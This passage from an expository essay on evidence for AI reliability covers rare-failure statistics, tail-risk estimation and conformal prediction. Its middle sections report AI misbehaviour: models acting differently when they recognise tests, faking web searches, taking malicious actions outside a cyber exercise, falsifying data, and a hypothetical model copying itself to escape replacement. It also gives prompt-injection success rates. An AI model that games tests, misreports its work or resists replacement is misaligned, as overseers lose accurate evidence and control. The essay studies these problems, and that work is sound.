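These figures hold only for that pair of rates. If the safer hypothesis were a rate of 1 in 100,000, the clean run would provide 0.74 bits of evidence and the harm 5.9. At higher rates, seeing one harm can even be evidence for the lower rate. Kaur compares 1% with 0.5% and says that at a 1% rate a clean run outweighs a single observed failure, but both results favour the lower rate. A tester should expect five harms at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so seeing only one favours 0.5%, as Kaur acknowledges elsewhere.

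The calculations assume that the prompts are independent and resemble those the model will receive in use, and that the scoring catches every harmful response. If the scorer misses half of the harmful responses, 299 prompts with no recorded failure are evidence only against a true failure rate of 2% or higher.

Better tests can provide more evidence than longer ones. In Kaur's illustrative example, an expert red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, it provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts provide when comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. To measure the 90%, testers would have to try the campaign on models they already know to be dangerous, and developers rarely report such results. A campaign also counts as one trial however many prompts it contains,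 because the expert chooses each prompt based on the last response.

### Tests that repeat one another

Test cases often resemble one another too closely to count as independent. Suppose the hospital made its 10,000 orders by writing 400 templates and producing 25 variants of each. If the checker handles one variant safely, it will probably handle the others safely too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by the design effect:

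design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

where *k* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a group go together. With 25 variants and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 10,000 orders are worth about 2,900 independent ones. The upper bound rises to about 1 in 1,000, which allows 100 fatal errors in the year instead of 30. If all the variants of a template always gave the same result, the hospital would in effect have tested 400 orders, and the bound would allow about 750. Kaur points out that this correction is only a rough guide for clean records and recommends modelling the groups directly.

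Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic tried 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and found four prompts that led to a response worse than a standard refusal. This result is consistent with a rate of between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts. But a user's risk depends on the share of responses that are harmful, and the report doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were. About half the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful.

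The language-model services that Zhao discusses have further sources of dependence, such as earlier turns in a conversation or documents that the system retrieves for many users. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may be correlated. The assessor also states how confident they are that one failure makes the next more or less likely.

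Dependence between errors affects the coming year of use as well as the tests. Suppose a system causes an average of one fatal error a year. If the errors are independent, about 37% of years will have none. If they come ten at a time, perhaps because of a faulty update, about 90% of years will have none. A first year without a fatal error would then be weak evidence that the system is safe.

### Driverless cars

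Some records with few or no failures do become very large. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a fatal event to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher.

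Zhao and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to the same target. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. At the time, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles.

*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. This is almost exactly RAND's distance, but RAND's figure applies only if nobody died. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would have had about three fatal crashes over that distance. If driverless cars had one, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles. Waymo's announcement at 170 million miles reported a 92% reduction in crashes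 with "serious or fatal injuries", but that figure doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries, so it can't show whether the cars meet RAND's standard for deaths.

The evidence about injuries is much stronger. Waymo says its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance could plausibly change a count of 185 by only about 15% in either direction, so it can't account for the difference.

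The human figure is harder to establish. Companies in the United States have to report crashes of driverless cars but not the miles driven, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The institute made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the results as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

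RAND estimated that driverless cars would need to drive about 5 billion miles to show that their fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. Zhao and colleagues would expect about 43 deaths over that distance. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in its 170-million-mile announcement, driving that far would take about 24 years.

All these miles came after the decision to put the cars on the road. Waymo describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to judge whether the cars are ready. A company can limit the harm by expanding in stages, with each stage without failures justifying a larger one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this called confidence bootstrapping, which uses conservative Bayesian inference to set the stages.

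The hospital could do something similar. On the uniform prior, its 10,000 clean tests justify 95% confidence that the next 526 orders will contain no fatal error. If those are clean, it could allow 554 more, and so on. But it would need about a hundred stages before it could be 95% confident in a full year, and on the same prior the chance of completing them all without a fatal error is 0.5%. Stages limit how many patients are at risk before someone can intervene, but they don't make a first death unlikely.

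Software updates add a further difficulty. Suppose a car has the 69 million clean miles it needs, and the company then replaces its software. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 99% sure the new version is no worse needs another 19 million clean miles. An assessor who is only 80% sure needs 170 million, more than the 69 million the old version needed. This is because the assessor had strong grounds for confidence in the old design, but has only the comparison with it to support the new one.

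### Extrapolating from the worst cases tested

A clean record treats every pass alike, although some passes may have been much closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to predict failures that the tests didn't contain. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful response. They call this its elicitation probability and forecast the highest one likely to occur in use:

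1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each test query, either by running it many times or by calculating how probable the model makes a particular harmful text.
2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

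Suppose the hospital's checker is a language model, and that in a test of 1,000 orders, the most dangerous 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal answer, while the worst order has a chance of 1 in 100,000. If *p* is the chance of a fatal answer, −ln *p* falls by a sixth between these two points, from 13.8 to 11.5. If the straight-line trend continues, −ln *p* for the worst order falls by another sixth each time the number of orders grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 orders would then have a chance of about 1 in 15,000, and the worst of 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 3,000.

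Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, and 34% of them were too low. The method is accurate enough to distinguish a remote danger from a likely one, but not to distinguish 3 deaths from 30, which the hospital's managers would also want to do.

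The method needs a measure of how close each pass came to failure. If the dose checker always gives the same answer to the same order, every elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, and a test without failures yields only zeros. The hospital would need some other measure, such as how far each approved dose was from a lethal one.

The forecast also depends on the line staying straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, with queries from the same source. A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), shows that the method can fail even then if a type of task is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. The line then describes only the other tasks and may badly underestimate the risk. At the hospital, orders for children with kidney disease could be such a type. The paper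 also reports natural prompts whose scores in deployment were above the fitted line.

Other researchers estimate the risk of a single prompt more efficiently. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of responding harmfully, 500 ordinary samples will contain no harmful response 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities this small from just 500 samples. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful responses often, and weight each response by

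(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe model)

In importance sampling, if the unsafe version gives a particular fatal answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence in the unsafe version's output counts as 1/10,000 of a failure.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unreliable when the unsafe version seldom produces some of the original's failures. For example, a version trained to recommend overdoses of gentamicin might hardly ever recommend an overdose of morphine, and the hospital would then probably underestimate the total risk. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, repeatedly shifting effort towards the partly written responses that seem most likely to turn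 harmful.

Other methods search for inputs that trigger a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that these searches often find no trigger for the rarest failures, so the estimate is zero. The evaluator then has another record without failures and must again ask what the search could have missed.

All these methods need a person or a program that can recognise a harmful response. A hospital with a program that reliably recognises fatal doses could use it to estimate how often the checker approves them. It could also run the program on tonight's order before anyone gives the drug.

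## Whether tested cases represent deployed ones

The calculations about rare failures all assume that the hospital's test orders resemble the orders it will receive. A frequency measured in testing applies to a new case only if that case doesn't differ from the tested ones in any relevant way. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable for someone if, given what that person knows, reordering them wouldn't change the probability of any pattern of right and wrong answers.

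Suppose someone shuffles tonight's order in among the 10,000 test orders before anyone marks the answers. If 20 of the 10,001 answers are wrong and the doctor has no reason to single out tonight's order, the chance that its answer is wrong is 20 in 10,001, or about 0.2%, even if the errors aren't independent of one another. If the order is for a child, the doctor has such a reason, but the test included some orders for children, so the hospital can use the error rate on those instead. If the test included no orders like tonight's, the hospital has no such rate to use.

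Testing more orders of the same kind doesn't make the sample more representative. Suppose all the test orders came from day clinics, where the checker's error rate is 0.2%, and its error rate in intensive care is 3%. The 20 errors in 10,000 orders gave a 95% interval from about 0.12% to 0.31%. Testing a million orders from the same clinics would narrow the interval to between 0.19% and 0.21%. The hospital would be more certain of its estimate, but the estimate would still be 15 times too low for intensive care.

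### A different population or environment

The Covid detector that used the space above patients' shoulders could do well in one hospital and badly in another that positions patients differently. Driverless cars have a similar limit, called the operational design domain, which is the roads, weather and traffic in which a car operates. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this domain is part of any claim about a car's safety. A company that expands from dry cities to snowy ones therefore needs new evidence that its cars are safe.

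They also warn that data from real use don't automatically solve the problem. Under rules it has since changed, California required companies testing driverless cars on public roads to report their mileage and every disengagement, when the car stops driving itself and a human takes over. The disengagement rate depended on where each company chose to drive as well as on how good its cars were. A hospital that collects error reports after installing a dose checker has a similar difficulty, because the ward with the most reports may have the worst error rate, the most orders or the most careful nurses.

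Sometimes a system does something different in a test from what it does in use. Many safety tests describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) imagine asking a model that works inside an AI company whether it would secretly copy itself after learning that a version with more safety training will replace it. An agent in that position would have to recognize that it had a choice while reading through lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and an email about a new release. They conclude that a model's answers are unlikely to represent what agents built on it do, though they call their evidence preliminary.

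### A different version of the system

A developer may replace the model, the instructions or the drug database behind a product without changing its name, and the new version may behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations from releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of the 20 rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

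A behaviour called "calculator hacking" first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. No record of the previous model's behaviour, however long, would have shown this.

Rates also changed while the model kept the same name, often more within one release than between releases. Users may have started asking for different things, but OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during this time, so the data can't separate the effects of the two.

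### People who look for failures

The hospital's test estimates how often doctors' ordinary orders lead to errors. Suppose one order in ten million contains a wording that makes the checker approve an overdose. At 100,000 orders a year, that wording would come up about once a century in ordinary use, but someone who has found it and wants to cause harm can use it every time. Their orders are not exchangeable with the tested ones, because they chose the wording to get an overdose approved.

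OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, gives results for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks on average, a large improvement on the earlier figure of 96.23%. But if each new attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so for some of its other tests OpenAI lets the attacker adapt over several turns and counts a model as successful only if it withstands every attempt.

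Attackers also target particular systems. OpenAI built a fixed set of attacks using programs it had instructed to break its earlier models, so those models unsurprisingly do worse on the set than Astra does. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the set from an attacking program it hadn't used in training. This is a sensible precaution, but no test set can include the attacks that people will invent after the release.

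The opposite mistake is to treat results from such tests as failure rates for ordinary use. OpenAI builds another set of tests from real conversations that its models handled badly, and warns that the error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic.

### Systems that recognise tests

A language model may be able to tell from its input that it is taking a test. If it behaves differently when it can tell, the test results are a biased sample of its behaviour. Let *r* be the share of cases that the system takes for tests, *f₁* its failure rate on those cases, and *f₂* its failure rate on the rest. Its overall failure rate is

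r × f₁ + (1 − r) × f₂

Suppose a system classifies 90% of tests and 5% of real cases as tests, and that it fails on 0.1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 2% of the others. Its failure rate is then 0.29% in testing and about 1.9% in use. If it failed equally often on both groups, its ability to recognise tests would not distort the results. But if it recognised every test, testing would provide no direct evidence about *f₂*, its failure rate on cases it doesn't classify as tests.

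Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. Each model answered up to five questions about each of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. One question, for example, was whether someone wanted a task done or wanted to measure performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They calculated the probability that a random test transcript would score higher than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of three companies' model families, the newest model did best. Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, scored highest.

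When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seems to have identified most of the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

These results show what models can do when asked. To learn what they notice unprompted, researchers look for comments about testing in the reasoning models write before acting. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such comments in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at a high setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7% at the high setting. *SayDo* (2026), which tests how models respond to hazardous tasks for robots, found suspicion of being tested in 19% of episodes in which the model responded once and 6% of those in which it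 controlled a simulated robot step by step. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so these rates are probably too low.

There is less agreement about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This difference doesn't prove that suspicion made it more careful, because an obviously dangerous task could cause both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and should perhaps refuse to pour a liquid. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour, and did so.

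Experiments that change whether a model recognises a test give better evidence of how recognition affects its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say it was being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' comments about being tested had little effect on what they did, and another by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to doubt a test result, but it doesn't measure how wrong the result is.

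Recognizing a test can also make a system look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute doesn't yet know whether Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated. If so, these runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world.

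Some evaluators have decided that their test results can't show how a model will behave in real use. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs. But Apollo had just three days with a near-final version, and Astra often mentioned being tested, so Apollo doesn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Similarly, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests for blackmail and other extreme behaviour in an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model had often recognised the tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). This seems right, since readers might have treated a low failure rate as an estimate for real use.

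### Buses do not notice the census

A system that recognises tests may fail more or less often because it is being tested, so a failure rate that is accurate for every tested case can still be wrong for the next untested one. The courtroom cases don't have this problem. The Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses, and although a clerk may miscount them, counting doesn't change who owns them. The philosophers can therefore stipulate the percentage and argue about what a court may do with it.

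Gatecrasher would be a closer parallel if the rodeo's organisers had estimated the share of gatecrashers by posting inspectors at the gate on a few days. More people would have paid on those days, so the figure would have been a poor guide to the others. Even someone who thinks a court should rely on any sufficiently high probability would have no reason to rely on this figure, because it doesn't give the probability for an ordinary day.

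Choosing better cases can partly fix the other failures. The hospital can add orders from intensive care or repeat the test on the new version. But even a perfectly representative set of orders would not help if the system behaved differently because something in the setting revealed that it was a test.

### Testing on real usage

Williams and colleagues try to solve both problems by replaying real conversations:

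1. Take a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to check the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

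Across three releases, the correlation between the forecasts and the later rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation would have been just as high if every forecast had been ten times too low, so the size of the errors matters more. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's difficult prompts also cover, the method was right 92% of the time, while predictions based on the difficult prompts were close to chance, at 54%.

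Replaying conversations looks less impressive when compared with assuming that rates of misbehaviour will not change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It did best where a forecast is most useful, and was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed most. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which the method predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which was found in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and the real software. They calculate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

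The replayed conversations were also much harder for the model to distinguish from real use. On each of three measures of test recognition, the rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations. Agents are harder to test this way because a simulator has to invent the responses of the tools they use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra, and a judge that had to pick out the real version chose the replay 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Still, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models.

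In these replays, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. The gap didn't shrink when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed signs of recognising a test. This makes it less likely that Astra received fewer flags just because it recognised more tests, although it may have recognised some without mentioning it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, uses real conversations to check ordinary safety tests, comparing how often the model mentions being tested in each. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to get around the model's safeguards, where it sometimes pointed out what the user was doing. Outsiders without a company's traffic can replay public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues did this with conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average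 factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

The hospital could do much the same by running a new version of its checker on last month's orders before switching over. The test would then cover a realistic mix of patients and wards. But doctors may write orders less carefully once they expect the checker to catch mistakes, and last month's orders can't show that. The test would also miss failures too rare to appear in the sample.

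### Green emeralds and legal research

Even a representative test leaves open what its results are evidence of. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, approaches this through a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Now call an emerald "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue. Both descriptions fit every observation, but they predict different colors for an emerald first examined after that date. Projectibility is the question of whether a particular extension from observed cases to unobserved ones is warranted.

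An evaluator faces the same choice of descriptions. A model that passes a law exam may be good at legal reasoning, or only at answering legal questions when someone supplies the relevant texts. Both descriptions fit the exam results, and asking more questions of the same type won't show which is right. Similarly, a clean safety record can fit equally well a model that behaves well and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Goodman favoured descriptions that people had already used successfully in predictions. Reynolds doesn't claim to have a general solution, but wants evaluators to state which generalisation they are making and to test the differences that could make it wrong.

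Reynolds's main point is that every step in an argument can be warranted while the argument as a whole isn't, because one step may establish something other than what the next assumes. The advertising for some legal-research tools had this gap. The tools look up documents in an authoritative legal database and use them to write an answer, and the sellers claimed they were free of hallucination, meaning invented or false content. Because the database contains genuine cases, there was good reason to expect genuine documents, but nobody had shown that the tools' answers would be faithful to those documents. Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and that the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

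A chain can break even when its steps do meet. Suppose that in one study, the better a system does on a benchmark, the fewer defects its drafts contain. In a second study, lawyers catch 90% of the defects in the same systems' drafts. It seems to follow that the highest-scoring system will also have the fewest defects left after review. Here is an invented case with two systems in which it doesn't:

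| System | Defects in 100 drafts | Predicted after review | Actual after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Low benchmark score | 30 | 3 | 0 |

The lawyers caught 36 of the 40 defects, which is 90%, so both studies are correct. But the low-scoring system mostly invented citations, which are easy to catch, while the high-scoring one mostly left out cases that the lawyers didn't know to look for. The prediction requires the share of defects that lawyers catch *for each system*, and the second study gives only the average. The hospital would make the same mistake if it multiplied the checker's error rate from one study by another study's figure for the share of wrong doses that pharmacists catch, without asking whether pharmacists catch the errors this checker makes.

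Reynolds suggests that a direct study can sometimes replace the chain. A law firm could fix the exact version of a tool, choose two types of request, and count the defects in finished memos after its lawyers have reviewed them. This wouldn't show that the underlying model is good at legal reasoning, but the firm doesn't need to know that. It would need a new test when the tool changed.

### From responses to deployments

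Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against relying on benchmarks in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They distinguish claims about a model, its responses to fixed inputs, its interactions with users, and its deployment within an organisation. Most benchmarks test responses to fixed inputs. But one hospital could relay a model's first answer to a question about a drug interaction, while another could make the same model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. Testing the model alone could not reveal this difference in behaviour.

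They also examined 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user to check it. To test whether instructions affect this, they tried three models with four sets of instructions and had people rate 180 transcripts from 0 to 2. Instructions designed to help users check the answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2, but the older GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 whatever the instructions. A developer therefore can't assume that instructions that work with one model will work with another.

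Defenders of benchmarks can reply that testing every deployment separately would be expensive and that nobody could compare the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that comparison is useful, and propose testing models in a few standard set-ups. Defenders can also say that companies already measure their deployed products directly, but companies often measure clicks, retention and completed tasks, which don't show whether a user could have spotted a wrong answer.

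The defender's best reply is that the paper's conclusion is easy to accept because its title says "alone". Few people would infer a deployment's safety from a benchmark score and nothing else, and a score can still be useful evidence alongside what a hospital knows about its own set-up. Williams and colleagues' results support this reply. Their method tests only single responses, but it often predicted which kinds of misbehaviour would become more common in use. It succeeded where the difficult prompts failed, probably because the researchers sampled real conversations at random, while OpenAI had picked the difficult prompts from conversations that had already gone wrong. However, the method predicted how often bad responses would occur, not how often they would harm anyone.

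Bad results may also transfer to deployment more easily than good ones. If a model recommends lethal doses on a benchmark, a hospital that wants to use it needs a specific reason to think its own set-up would prevent such recommendations.

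## What a guarantee for one case can consist of

A doctor who can't learn enough from past orders to trust tonight's answer can look for evidence about that answer itself. The easiest to get is the system's own estimate of its confidence. Other kinds take more work, such as a range that contains the right dose at a guaranteed rate, a proof that a program can check, or a second calculation by a pharmacist. In each case, the doctor needs to know exactly what the guarantee covers and what has to be true for it to hold.

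### Confidence and abstention

Many AI systems can attach a confidence to an answer. Like a predicted risk, the confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate. If the dose checker attached a confidence of 99.8% to every answer, matching its success rate, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor would learn nothing new about tonight's order. To be useful for a single case, the confidence also has to discriminate, which means that it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

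To measure both qualities together, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 leading models, which newer ones have since replaced. The questions included spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from famous books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. For each question, a model chose one of four options and stated the probability *p* that it was right. Its Brier score is the average of

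(p − y)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% can expect a score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, so they would have scored better if they had guessed and said they were guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

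A good Brier score can come partly from getting many answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and if it had stated 82.7% confidence for every answer, it would have scored 0.143. It scored 0.103, so its confidence must have been higher, on average, for its right answers than for its wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have given the volunteer 0.208, a much larger gap than Gemini's, so the volunteer seems to have been better at telling which answers were right.

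Some systems are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited a small Apple language model that runs on people's devices. On factual questions, its average confidence was 98.8 out of 100. The probability that a random right answer had a higher confidence than a random wrong one was 0.47, where 0.5 would be chance. When a question rested on a false premise, such as that something nonexistent was real, the model still answered confidently 69% of the time.

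Asking the model the same question several times worked better. If its answers disagreed, a simple program made it abstain. This reduced confident answers to false-premise questions from 75% to 3% and raised accuracy on the questions it still answered from 43% to 83%. However, the method required several runs per question and left more questions unanswered.

Abstention could help the hospital in the same way. Suppose the dose checker had abstained on 300 of the 10,000 test orders, including 15 of the 20 it got wrong. The remaining 9,700 orders would contain five errors, or about 0.05%. A doctor who gets an answer could then rely on an error rate a quarter as high as before. But this rate still describes the whole group of orders that the checker answers, and the checker gave no sign of uncertainty on the five it got wrong. If it reads the same faulty dose table on every run, its answers will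 also agree every time, even when they are wrong.

A hospital can also assess a prediction using the data behind the model. In *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022) calculate distrust scores from how few past cases resemble the new one and how much the outcomes of similar cases vary. In their experiments, models did worse on cases with higher scores. They suggest that a judge could use such a score to explain why a risk prediction deserves no weight, for example because the data contain hardly anyone like the defendant. The hospital has tested only five gentamicin orders for children, so a new one would probably get a high score. A low score is less informative, because it depends on having measured similarity by the features that matter.

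### A range with a promised success rate

None of these scores comes with a promise about how often it will mislead. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, does. Suppose the hospital has a model that predicts the right dose in milligrams. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Train the model on one set of past orders.
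2. Take a separate set of, say, 999 orders with known right doses, and record how far each prediction was from the right dose.
3. Choose a coverage level, such as 90%, and list the errors from smallest to largest. Find the error in position (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900. Suppose it is 12 milligrams.
4. For tonight's patient, report the predicted dose plus or minus 12 milligrams.

If tonight's order is exchangeable with the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The error therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 900, in which case the right dose lies within the range. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce wide ranges.

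The 90% is an average over patients. If 2% of orders are for children, the method could cover the right dose for 91.5% of adults and only 16.5% of children:

0.98 × 91.5% + 0.02 × 16.5% = 90%

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25. A young patient would want a range that is right 95% of the time for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

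No useful method can guarantee coverage for every possible input without making assumptions about the data. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that if a method gives this guarantee whatever the data are like, its ranges have infinite average length at almost every input, except those with some chance of recurring exactly. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof. An example with a limited range of doses illustrates the reasoning. Suppose the right dose must lie between 0 and 500 milligrams, and no past patient had exactly the same weight, age and test results as tonight's patient. The hospital's records would look the same whether such a patient needs the usual dose or is equally likely to need any dose up to 500 milligrams. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in both situations can't distinguish them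 from the records, so the average length of its ranges has to be at least 450 milligrams, or 90% of the whole range.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker promise would be possible, such as at least 90% coverage in every group that makes up 2% or more of patients. There is an easy way to keep it, which is to run the ordinary method at a stricter level:

1 − 0.10 × 0.02 = 99.8%

The ranges then miss the right dose for only 0.2% of patients. Even if all those patients belonged to one group of 2%, the method would still cover 90% of that group. But a range with 99.8% coverage may be far too wide to use. Barber and colleagues proved that, when exact inputs never recur, no method that guarantees 90% coverage for every group of that size without assumptions can do essentially better. At most, it can save a little width by sometimes returning an empty range.

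One remedy is to name the groups in advance. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, show how to guarantee coverage in each of them, even when they overlap, much as multicalibration does for predicted risks. In the simpler of their two versions, coverage in a group *G* is at least the chosen level and exceeds it by at most

k / ((n + 1) × P(G))

where *k* is the number of groups, *n* the number of past cases and *P(G)* the group's share of them. With 10,000 orders and three groups (all orders, children's orders and gentamicin orders), the hospital could promise between 90% and 91.5% coverage for children.

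Naming smaller groups eventually makes the ranges useless. If the hospital ran the four-step method on only the five gentamicin orders for children, step 3 would require the sixth smallest of five errors, which doesn't exist, so the range would be infinite. The hospital would need at least nine such orders for a finite range with 90% coverage. The infinite range is less misleading than the 0% error rate from the same five orders, because nobody could mistake it for evidence that the system performs well on them.

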